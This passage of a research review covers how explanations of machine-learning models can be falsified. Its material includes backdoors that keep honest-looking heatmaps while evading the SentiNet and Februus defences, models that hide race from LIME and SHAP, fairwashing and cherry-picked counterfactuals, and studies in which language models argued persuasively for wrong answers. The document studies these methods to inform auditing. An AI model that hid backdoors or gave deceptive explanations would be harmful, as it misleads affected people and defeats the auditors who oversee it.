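When an image contains the trigger, the network still recognises the object, but the heatmap shows a square unrelated to it. When the attack targeted Grad-CAM, accuracy was about 92% on ordinary images and 89% on images with the trigger. A single network could also respond to four triggers, each of which made the heatmap show a different shape.

Noppel and colleagues use the term "red herring" for an attack in which a trigger changes the network's decision and replaces the explanation map with a distracting one. The trigger changed the decision to "automobile" in at least 99.4% of the images from other classes. The map showed a square, a fixed blotchy pattern or the reverse of the genuine map. The blotchy pattern is meant to make the analyst think the explanation method has failed and set the image aside.

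A backdoor can change the network's decision while keeping the original heatmap. With an ordinary backdoor, the heatmap tends to highlight the trigger, because the trigger caused the decision. Noppel and colleagues trained the network so that the heatmap for an image with the trigger matches the one the original network would have produced without it. The network then classifies a picture of a dog as an "automobile", while the heatmap still highlights the dog's head. The trigger changed the decision in at least 99.8% of cases.

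This last outcome defeats security software that uses heatmaps to find triggers. SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights, pastes it onto clean images and checks whether their classification changes. The overlap between this region and the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.7 for an ordinary backdoor and below 0.01 for the disguised one. The accuracy of SentiNet's final step, which separates images with triggers from clean ones, fell from at least 99% to at most 65%, where guessing gives 50%. A related tool, Februus, paints over the highlighted region. It cut the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that discards part of what the network learned in its normalisation layers.

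Noppel and colleagues also attacked a network that detects malicious Android apps. The trigger was a set of web addresses that an attacker can add without affecting how the app works. Every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless. The explanation listed ten features that are common in harmless apps, and this list matched the attackers' target 99.9% of the time. For apps without the trigger, the backdoor reduced the share of malware warnings that were correct from 66% to 57%, although the network caught more of the real malware.

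### Salience hoaxes

An automated check might flag heatmaps whose statistics look unusual. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) designed a form of passive fooling that matches one such statistic, the map's entropy. Entropy measures how widely a map spreads its relevance, and a map that spreads it evenly over n cells has an entropy of ln n. Some networks trained on both labels and maps of the important regions produce heatmaps with an average entropy of 3.35. Piland and colleagues' target map, which they call a salience-hoax activation map, highlights 28 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid, so its entropy is ln 28, or 3.33. All the highlighted cells lie towards the edge of the image.

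The first test used a network that detects fraud in photographs of eyes, such as a printout or a patterned contact lens presented to an iris scanner. Networks trained with the hoax map were 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for networks trained with regions people had marked as important. In the example images, Grad-CAM highlighted the edges, as intended.

For the second test, Piland and colleagues briefly fine-tuned four ImageNet networks on the hoax map and compared the heatmaps before and after. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average squared change in the Grad-CAM maps was between 0.10 and 0.25. These are large changes, since changing every pixel by half the scale would give 0.25. They did not report the networks' accuracy after this fine-tuning, so the only evidence that the decisions survive comes from the eye photographs. The researchers' purpose was to test DiffGradCAM,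 a variant of Grad-CAM that they propose as a remedy.

### A biased model that hides from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered copies of an input, so the manipulations described so far don't apply to them directly. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that these copies often look artificial. For example, adding random noise to a real court record can give the defendant 2.6 previous convictions. A model that can tell such records from real ones can use race to decide about real people and some harmless feature to decide about artificial records. LIME bases its explanation mostly on the artificial records, so it reports the harmless feature.

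Slack and colleagues took models that used only race or gender and disguised them. They measured how often the forbidden feature no longer ranked first in the explanation, and how often the disguised model still made the same decision as the original biased model.

| Data | Forbidden feature | LIME: lost first place | LIME: same decision | SHAP: lost first place | SHAP: same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
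| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | Race | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. For one court record, its score for race went from -0.42 to 0, and its score for the harmless feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. On the Communities and Crime data, the disguised model made a different decision from the biased one in a quarter of cases, so it lost some of the discrimination it was supposed to hide. The disguise also depended on the explanation method, and models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

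In a later paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input, such as a higher income, that would have led to a better outcome. Many programs find this change by a step-by-step search, and the result can depend on where the search starts. Slack and colleagues trained a network for which the suggested changes looked about equally demanding for two groups, with average difficulty scores of 35.7 and 35.3. When they made a small secret adjustment to the favoured group's records before the search, that group's score fell to 1.8. An auditor who checked ordinary records would see equal treatment, while the owner could offer favoured people a route about twenty times easier. With three other search methods, the advantage was smaller, between 2.3 and 4.5 times.

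### Absurd maps and believable ones

Many of these falsified maps would not fool a person who looked at them, because an honest heatmap doesn't look like a smiley, a 42 or a bright square. Noppel and colleagues concede that an analyst would notice the square and that a reversed map is rather obvious on images. Viering and colleagues think the flat and smiley heatmaps are easy to detect, and that someone who saw many of the random patterns might realise they are nonsense. The frame maps of Heo and colleagues and the salience hoaxes highlight the edges of the image, where there is often nothing of interest. The hoaxes match the spread of honest maps, which could help them pass a statistical test, but they would not fool a viewer who sees that the edge is bright and the eye is dark. None of these studies reports testing whether people noticed the falsified maps.

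The absurdity is partly deliberate, because a 42 in the heatmap makes it easy to see that the manipulation worked, and Anders's theorem allows any target. But a fixed picture is also easier to produce than a believable map, which has to highlight a wrong but sensible object in each new image. The elephant and fire engine experiment comes closest to producing such maps, and it failed on DenseNet121 and half failed on VGG19. There is therefore little evidence that a supplier can produce believable false heatmaps on demand.

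The backdoors that keep the original map avoid this problem, because an unmodified network would produce the same map. Viewers can easily notice the wrong decision instead, such as a dog classified as an automobile. Such an error would be harder to notice on a medical scan, but Noppel and colleagues tested only everyday objects, traffic signs and apps.

The objection is much weaker for explanations that list features. A loan decision that seems to depend on income and taxes looks normal, as does an income prediction in which race and sex have no weight. For the German Credit data, Slack and colleagues chose loan payments relative to income as the harmless feature, which a customer would expect a bank to consider. For the other two datasets, they used meaningless features they had invented, which a reader might question. The ten features in the malware case are all ordinary app functions,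 so a single explanation would not look suspicious, but an analyst who compared several apps might notice that the lists were nearly identical.

A viewer who sees an absurd map may not suspect tampering. A badly trained network can rely on the background of an image, and an accurate heatmap would then highlight the background. The viewer may instead conclude that the network is poor or that Grad-CAM has failed. Either conclusion would hurt a supplier who wants the network to look trustworthy, but it would suit an intruder who only needs the analyst to set one image aside.

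## Altering or selecting an explanation after it has been computed

Editing the scores of a genuine map can produce a believable false one without changing the network or the image. Schneider and colleagues chose this approach because it is much simpler than inventing an explanation and the result stays close to what the recipient expects. They assume that people find the truth most convincing, so an edited true explanation should arouse less suspicion than one made from scratch.

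They tested the idea on two convolutional networks that classify text. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 87% accuracy, and the other sorted abstracts of scientific papers into seven fields with 75% accuracy. Grad-CAM scored each word, and the explanation showed only the words that supported the decision.

### Omission and noise

The two edits have short definitions. If Hᵢ is the honest score of word i and H′ᵢ is the score the recipient sees, then

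omission: H′ᵢ = 0 if word i is on a list of words to hide, and H′ᵢ = Hᵢ otherwise

multiplicative noise: H′ᵢ = Hᵢ × (1 + rᵢ), where rᵢ is a random number between −k and k

Suppose a network reads a job application and recommends hiring the applicant. The table below shows four of the words and their scores. The noise strength is k = 0.5, and the random factors for the first three words are 1.4, 0.6 and 1.2.

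| Word | Honest score | After omitting "he" | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| experience | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| he | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| degree | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that wants to hide a forbidden criterion would do better to omit it from the explanation than to add noise, because noise of any strength k below 1 leaves every relevant word with a positive score. Noise can still change the order of the words, as it does here with "he" and "degree". Two words can swap places if the larger score is less than (1 + k) / (1 − k) times the smaller one, or 3 times at k = 0.5 and 1.5 times at k = 0.2.

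Noise makes a model harder for competitors to copy. But the random factors average 1, so a competitor who collects the same word's scores from many documents can average out much of the noise.

A company that applies either edit to all its explanations will still give some people a true one. Omitting "he" doesn't change the explanation if the application doesn't contain the word or if the word had no influence on the decision.

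In the experiments, the hidden words were chosen at random and together accounted for a set percentage of the total relevance. A company hiding its use of gender would have a harder task, because it would also have to think of less obvious words, such as the name of a girls' school.

### True and false decisions, true and false explanations

The person who edits the explanation may also change the decision, so Schneider and colleagues distinguish four combinations of decision and explanation. Two of the paper's two-letter labels switch meaning between its diagram and its experiments, so this section describes the combinations in words. The examples use a bank whose network recommends granting or refusing loans.

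| Reported decision | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own | Honest | The network refuses the loan, and the customer sees the real reasons. |
| The network's own | Falsified | The network refuses the loan, and the bank deletes "gender" from the reasons. |
| Altered | Honest for the reported decision | The network grants the loan, but an employee reports a refusal with the genuine Grad-CAM map for "refuse". |
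| Altered | Falsified | The employee reports a refusal and also deletes "gender" from the map for "refuse". |

Schneider and colleagues illustrate an altered decision with a matching explanation using a review of an old Warner film. They show the review once labelled "positive" and once labelled "negative", each time with the Grad-CAM map for that label. The reviewer enjoyed the film but complained that one actor was badly miscast, so the text contains words that could support either label. The researchers later showed pairs like this to people.

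### Two measures of fidelity

Explanation fidelity measures how close the explanation is to the reference explanation:

explanation fidelity = 1 − ‖H − H′‖ / ‖H‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the job application, the honest scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 have a length of √0.49 = 0.7. Omitting "he" changes one score by 0.3, so the fidelity is 1 − 0.3/0.7 = 0.57. Omitting "experience" would lower it to 0.14, and omitting "and" would leave it at 1. The noise in the table gives a fidelity of 0.61, so by this measure it distorts the explanation slightly less than hiding the applicant's gender does.

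Decision fidelity measures whether someone could work out the model's decision from the input and the explanation:

decision fidelity = −L(g(X, H′), Y)

Here X is the input, Y is the decision of the honest model, and g is a classifier that predicts the decision from the input and the explanation. L is the classifier's error, which can be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The best possible value is then 0 and the worst is −1.

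An explanation can do badly on one measure and well on the other. If the company doubles every score in the job application, the difference between the doubled list and the honest one is as long as the honest list itself, so the explanation fidelity falls to 0, the same as for a blank explanation. Yet the doubled scores point to "hire" as clearly as before, and software that rescales the scores so that the brightest word gets 1 would draw the same heatmap. More generally, Schneider and colleagues argue that if someone multiplies each feature's score by a positive number fixed for that feature, a classifier can learn those numbers from examples and still predict every decision correctly.

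The bank employee who alters the decision gets the opposite result. The reference explanation is defined for the reported decision, so the genuine map for "refuse" has a perfect explanation fidelity of 1. The decision fidelity is low, because the map suggests a refusal but the network granted the loan.

Decision fidelity also fails to detect the omissions that matter most in discrimination cases. Schneider and colleagues describe a hiring model that takes gender into account, and a candidate whose qualifications and social skills would be enough on their own. An explanation that leaves out gender still leads to the right decision, so it receives the highest score. The classifier g can even predict the decision from the input alone, without using the explanation, a problem Schneider and colleagues encountered when building a detector on the same principle.

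A customer can't calculate either measure, because the deceiver is hiding the honest scores needed for explanation fidelity and the honest model's decision needed for decision fidelity.

### Choosing a flattering account of a model

An edited explanation contains scores that the agreed method never produced, and an auditor with access to the model could detect the edit by rerunning the method. A provider can avoid that risk by generating many explanations with that method and showing the most convenient one.

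Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a program called LaundryML that automates the choice. It explains a complicated model by a rule list, a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Many different rule lists can imitate the same model about equally well, and some of them treat men and women more equally than the model does. LaundryML looks for lists with a low value of

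(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rule list and the model decide differently. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. The company raises β to make the list look fairer and λ to make it shorter. LaundryML needs only the model's decisions and produces a set of rule lists for the company to choose from.

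Aïvodji and colleagues imagined a group of people who sue a company and demand one explanation for all its decisions about them. They used US census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and Florida criminal records, where it predicts reoffending. For each setting of β and λ, they generated 50 rule lists, kept those at most half as unfair as the model, and chose the one that agreed with the model most often.

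| Data | Groups compared by | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran an auditing tool that ranks features by influence. Gender ranked second in the income model but last in the rule list, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

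The income result is the more worrying of the two because its rule list contradicts the model less often. On the criminal records, about one in four people in the group would receive an explanation that implies the opposite of the decision they got, and the company would have trouble defending the rule list if they compared explanations. On the census data used for the income result, only about one person in eleven would receive such an explanation. Both rule lists also tended to fit slightly worse on people outside the group, which could cause the company trouble if more people joined the lawsuit.

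The models in this test were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, but LaundryML also found usable rule lists for a simple neural network.

A company that answers one complaint at a time has an easier job. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women from the census data whom the model had rejected and whose neighbourhood (the people with the most similar records) showed unequal treatment. With β = 0.9, LaundryML found a rule list for every one of them that gave the same decision as the model and had zero unfairness in that neighbourhood. These requirements were easy to meet, because the fidelity test only checked the decision for the woman who complained. A single rule that rejects everybody would pass it and treat both groups equally. But a woman who sees only her own explanation could not tell how badly the rule fits her neighbours.

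### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations give the provider even more choice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a woman who is refused a loan. She would have got it with a higher income and two more years of work, but also if she had been a man. Both explanations are true, and she is told only the first.

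Calling the first answer cherry-picked requires a rule for which answer the bank should have given. Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if the provider's models and methods can produce another one that ranks higher under the provider's own criterion. The bank said it preferred explanations that change as few features as possible. Changing gender alone is one change, and changing income and years of work is two, so the gender explanation ranks higher and the first answer is cherry-picked.

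The bank can get around the definition by choosing its criterion after looking at the candidates. Hinns and colleagues work through a case in which a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job earns €25,000. Two of the changes that would get her the loan are these:

| Change | Features changed | Distance from her record |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €28,000 and be a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| Earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

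The distance treats a switch of gender or job type as 1 and scales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The distance in the first row is therefore √(0.3² + 1²), and in the second it is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²). Counting changed features and minimising distance are both standard criteria. If the bank says it counts changed features, it has to show her the first explanation, but if it says it minimises distance, it can show her the second without breaking its rule.

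Hinns and colleagues then tested how much an auditor would notice. They used the census data, a random forest, and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. Ten runs of DiCE gave each person ten candidate explanations. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor had the model, the code and all the random starting points, and could repeat every run.

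When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor found that the reported explanations were often not the closest ones. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features, checking the first ten people revealed nothing, because candidates often tied for the fewest changes and the provider could pick a harmless one. Checking 100 people exposed the provider in eight cases. An auditor who drew ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

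An auditor might instead look for explanations that are worse than they should be. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, averaging each run's results across 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so limiting which features it can change can lead it to a simpler explanation. Average quality is therefore a poor sign of cherry-picking, at least with DiCE.

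Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators set the criterion and the random starting points in advance for each industry. By publishing its code, a provider can show that a reported explanation is reproducible, but it cannot show that it never tried and discarded others.

### What TikTok and Facebook tell their users

Audits of social media platforms show what happens in everyday use to short explanations of why a user is seeing a video or an advertisement.

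The clearest example of a false explanation comes from TikTok. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts, so they knew exactly what each had done. One account never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. Every explanation in the study also included generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country.

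The most controlled evidence on Facebook comes from *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018). The researchers placed their own advertisements, so they knew what targeting they had requested and could compare it with the explanations users received. Of the 135 campaigns they aimed at volunteers who had installed a browser extension, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

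The explanations named at most one of the targeting attributes, however many the advertiser had chosen. Most also listed other reasons that "may" have played a part, sometimes including attributes the advertiser had never selected. Andreou and colleagues call such explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because they mention the false reason only as a possibility. They had only 35 volunteers, mostly colleagues and relatives, but a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that the explanations were not reliably complete or correct.

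Facebook seemed to pick the attribute that the largest number of users shared. This lets a dishonest advertiser control the explanation without access to Facebook's software. Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, told the news site Quartz that if the findings hold for other advertisers, an advertiser can predict which explanation a user will see. Quartz gives the example of an advertisement that discriminates by race, for which Facebook would presumably show a generic reason instead, such as living in New York.

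Facebook told Quartz that users consistently preferred a few reasons to a detailed list, and that it was working to fix explanations that mentioned a location when the advertiser had not chosen one. It also said it reviews advertisements before they run. The preference for short explanations is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Facebook would show the most common attribute, which is usually the least informative.

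A later audit, *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024), collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users. Some were for things available only nearby, such as local events or property listings. For 67% of these local advertisements, Facebook's explanation for showing the advertisement listed only generic criteria such as age, gender, language and living in the United States. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta, Facebook's owner, now lets AI choose the audience but still explains only the advertiser's choices. They could not confirm this, because Meta does not disclose which advertisements use the AI tools. If they are right, an explanation could be accurate about the advertiser's choices and still leave out the main reason the user saw the advertisement.

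None of these audits proves that a platform meant to deceive. A careless template or an outdated explanation system could produce the same errors, and comparing explanations with known facts cannot show why an explanation is wrong.

Researchers made all the falsified saliency maps in the laboratory studies, and there appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately falsifying one in a deployed system. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The auditors caught TikTok's error because they knew their account had never commented, and Facebook's because they had chosen the targeting themselves. A loan applicant or patient who receives a heatmap has no such knowledge to check it against.

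## Experiments on whether people notice false explanations

Some falsified explanations contain clues that a person could spot without access to the model. The reported decision may contradict the text it is about, or a heatmap may be brightest over an empty part of the image. A few experiments have tested whether people notice these clues, with participants ranging from paid online workers to hospital doctors.

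### Film reviews with the wrong label

Schneider and colleagues came closest to testing falsified Grad-CAM maps on people. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 25 film reviews. Each review came with either the network's own label or the flipped one, chosen at random, and Grad-CAM's genuine highlights for that label. Participants rated how far they agreed that the classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

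Schneider and colleagues then removed people who had spent less than five seconds per question or had given the same answer 25 times, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers. Average agreement was 3.74 for the network's own decisions and 3.58 for the flipped ones. A gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such studies if people could not tell the two apart (p = 0.008). Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations often fool individuals, but that people can detect them collectively.

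Careful reading would have produced a much larger gap. If the network's 87% accuracy held for the reviews in the study, a perfect reader who gave every correct label a 5 and every wrong label a 1 would average about 4.5 for the network's own decisions and 1.5 for the flipped ones, a difference of about 3. The participants' averages differed by 0.16. They tended to agree with whatever label they saw, even though the review was on the screen.

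These results don't show that the highlighted words fooled the participants, because no group saw the labels without highlights. Participants might have been just as agreeable with no explanation. Many may not have read the reviews. The sample review in the paper is more than 100 words long and takes about half a minute to read, but the study kept people who averaged five seconds per question.

The significance test treats all 3,500 answers as independent, although each person gave 25. People differ in how readily they agree and how carefully they read. If a few careful readers spotted most of the flipped labels and everyone else spotted none, the averages would still differ, but the result would be weak evidence of how another 140 people would do.

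The participants also never saw an explanation edited by omission or noise, although Schneider and colleagues built automatic detectors for both. The flipped labels were probably easier to notice, because a reader can check a label against the review but has nothing to check against when someone deletes a word from the explanation of a correct decision.

Collective detection also requires many people to judge explanations from the same source and pool their answers. A customer who receives one explanation of one decision can't do that.

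### Hiding race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested people who cared about what they were judging. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students most often chose to leave out race and gender and to include past time in jail and missed court dates.

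The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They made it out of readable if-then rules so they could show it to some of the students and check that people who knew how it worked would reject it. Each of the other students saw one of three summaries of the model, also written as rules. All 41 students in this part of the study said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

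| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | Hidden | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | Hidden | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from about ten people (9.1% is one person in eleven), so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The effect of hiding race and gender is too large to be chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether they had seen race and gender in the rules.

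A summary can leave out race and gender and still match almost all of the model's decisions, because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw such a summary still trusted the model.

Nearly all the students who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the model, so these students weren't careless. The others had nothing to notice, because each saw a single summary that looked reasonable and would have passed a check against the model's decisions.

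In a follow-up, six more students could ask for other summaries, such as one showing how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that being able to ask questions helps more than studying one explanation closely. This also requires software that answers the questions accurately, which a company trying to hide something might not provide.

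Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. They trained a small network to predict how people respond to an AI's recommendation and the feature scores that come with it, then used the network to find scores that would push people towards biased judgements. In one task, they tried to make participants expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. In the other tasks, participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic.

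In total, 310 people saw the manipulated scores and 603 saw honest LIME or SHAP scores. Everyone who worked on the same case got the same recommendation, and the researchers designed the manipulated scores to support it. For each task, Li and Yin compared how often participants wrongly answered yes about each of the two groups, and how often they wrongly answered no. The manipulation significantly widened the gap between the groups in wrong yes answers in the income and reoffending tasks, and in wrong no answers in the task about biased texts. The other five comparisons showed no significant effect.

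Participants also rated the explanations for qualities such as usefulness and transparency. Ratings did not differ significantly between manipulated and unmanipulated scores, and Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because someone could find one score odd and still rate the explanation as useful.

The ratings also didn't change when Li and Yin used the same technique to steer people towards correct answers, which improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. Ratings like these seem to depend very little on what the scores contain. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect tampering would probably miss it.

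### Clinicians and heatmaps that highlight the wrong place

Clinicians who see a heatmap on a chest X-ray have an advantage over most people who are given an AI's explanation, because they know where signs of pneumonia should be. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that tested whether this knowledge helps. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the trial in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants a series of realistic cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

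An AI model also rated how likely each cause was. In half of the cases with AI advice, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased version gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For the model biased by age, the heatmaps highlighted the bones instead of the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

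Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points this rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | -11.3 | -9.1 |

The heatmaps seem to have offset about 2 points of the harm from the biased models, but this improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The trial therefore does not establish whether heatmaps help somewhat, but it rules out that they fully protected clinicians.

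These heatmaps were genuine and clearly showed that the model was faulty. Many clinicians still followed the model, perhaps because they attributed the odd highlights to the heatmap rather than the model. Jabbour said the problem was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating.

A deceiver could move the highlight from the bones to the lungs, which would remove the only visible sign of the problem. If clinicians often fail to act on a map that highlights the bones, they are unlikely to catch the falsified one. However, the trial measured diagnoses, so some clinicians may have noticed the odd map and still believed the prediction.

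Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong and checking whether clinicians agreed with it. Two found that explanations improved safety, two found that they reduced it, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Explanations thus seem to raise trust more reliably than they help people catch errors, which could help anyone who supplies a false one.

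In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions in a test that deliberately included misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. One positive study showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other gave them arguments for and against a diagnosis. Neither relied on ordinary heatmaps, and they had only 16 and 10 participants.

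Ud Din and colleagues also discuss two experiments that fell outside their main comparison because people had designed the explanations by hand. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. In the other, researchers tracked physicians' eyes and found that the physicians paid no more attention to the heatmap when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

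Specialists can recognise a bad heatmap, though. Ten radiologists who assessed heatmaps for prostate scans rated them poorly, mainly because the highlights were misplaced. They were evaluating the maps, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's trial were trying to diagnose a patient, which may be why the radiologists objected to the errors while the clinicians often followed the model. The comparison is loose because the scans and models also differed.

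### Written explanations of wrong answers

Several experiments have tested how people respond when a language model gives a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people each saw 40 exam-style questions with an answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations, and the researchers instructed it to argue for the wrong answers. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and then picked the main reason for their rating, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

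Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on explanations can't tell when the answer is wrong.

This comparison has a selection problem because people gave their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognises an error is likely to say they used their own knowledge, which removes them from the comparison.

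Suppose that 20 out of 100 people know the answer to a question and, citing their own knowledge, rate their trust in a wrong answer at 2 and in a right answer at 6. The other 80 cite the explanation and rate both answers 4.5. Looking only at those 80 would show no gap, but average trust across all 100 people is 4.0 for the wrong answer and 4.8 for the right one. The comparison of 4.53 with 4.59 likewise leaves out many of the people who caught the error.

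Across all the answers in the experiment, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones on a seven-point scale. This gap was small on average but varied widely.

| Cases | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
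| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more, by 0.20 points, on hard questions. The same reversal appears in business and medicine, where a layperson may have no way to check a confident claim. These comparisons avoid the selection problem because they don't depend on what people said about their own reasoning.

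Fan and colleagues also studied what makes a false explanation persuasive. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. Their ranking of 126 style combinations is less reliable because each combination appeared with only about 50 wrong answers on average, so the top places may partly reflect luck. The researchers also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy before the experiment, so participants saw a persuasive selection.

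The experiment had no group that saw the answers without explanations, but *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) included one. Its 80 participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of them also saw an invented explanation for each prediction. ChatGPT had written each explanation around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, so it was unrelated to how the prediction was made.

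People who saw invented explanations were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions and more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. Only 31 people completed the full trust questionnaire, and the two groups differed from the start. Those who would later see explanations took longer over their first guesses and got 70% right, compared with 63% in the other group, so they may have had more reason to stick with their own opinion. The study mainly shows that people can report more trust in an AI while following its suggestions less.

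A careful reader could have realised that some of those explanations did not describe how the predictions were made. The AI had supposedly been given only the title, singer, country and lyrics, but one explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery" and the song's upbeat tempo.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (May 2026) compared several kinds of written explanation with no explanation. Their 125 participants had finished high school, but few could solve the problems used in the study, which were science and mathematics problems from an Indian university entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

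Everyone saw the AI's answer, and one group of 25 saw only that. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table's last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
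|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. This fits the small clinical study in which arguments on both sides helped. People accepted wrong answers more often when they saw only the argument in favour than when they saw no explanation.

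These differences are small and could easily be chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the group shown arguments for and against accepted only about seven fewer than the group with no explanation. In Palod and colleagues' own figures, the summary also helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although the paper says only arguments for and against did both. The reasoning trace led to the same overall accuracy as those arguments, 60.4%.

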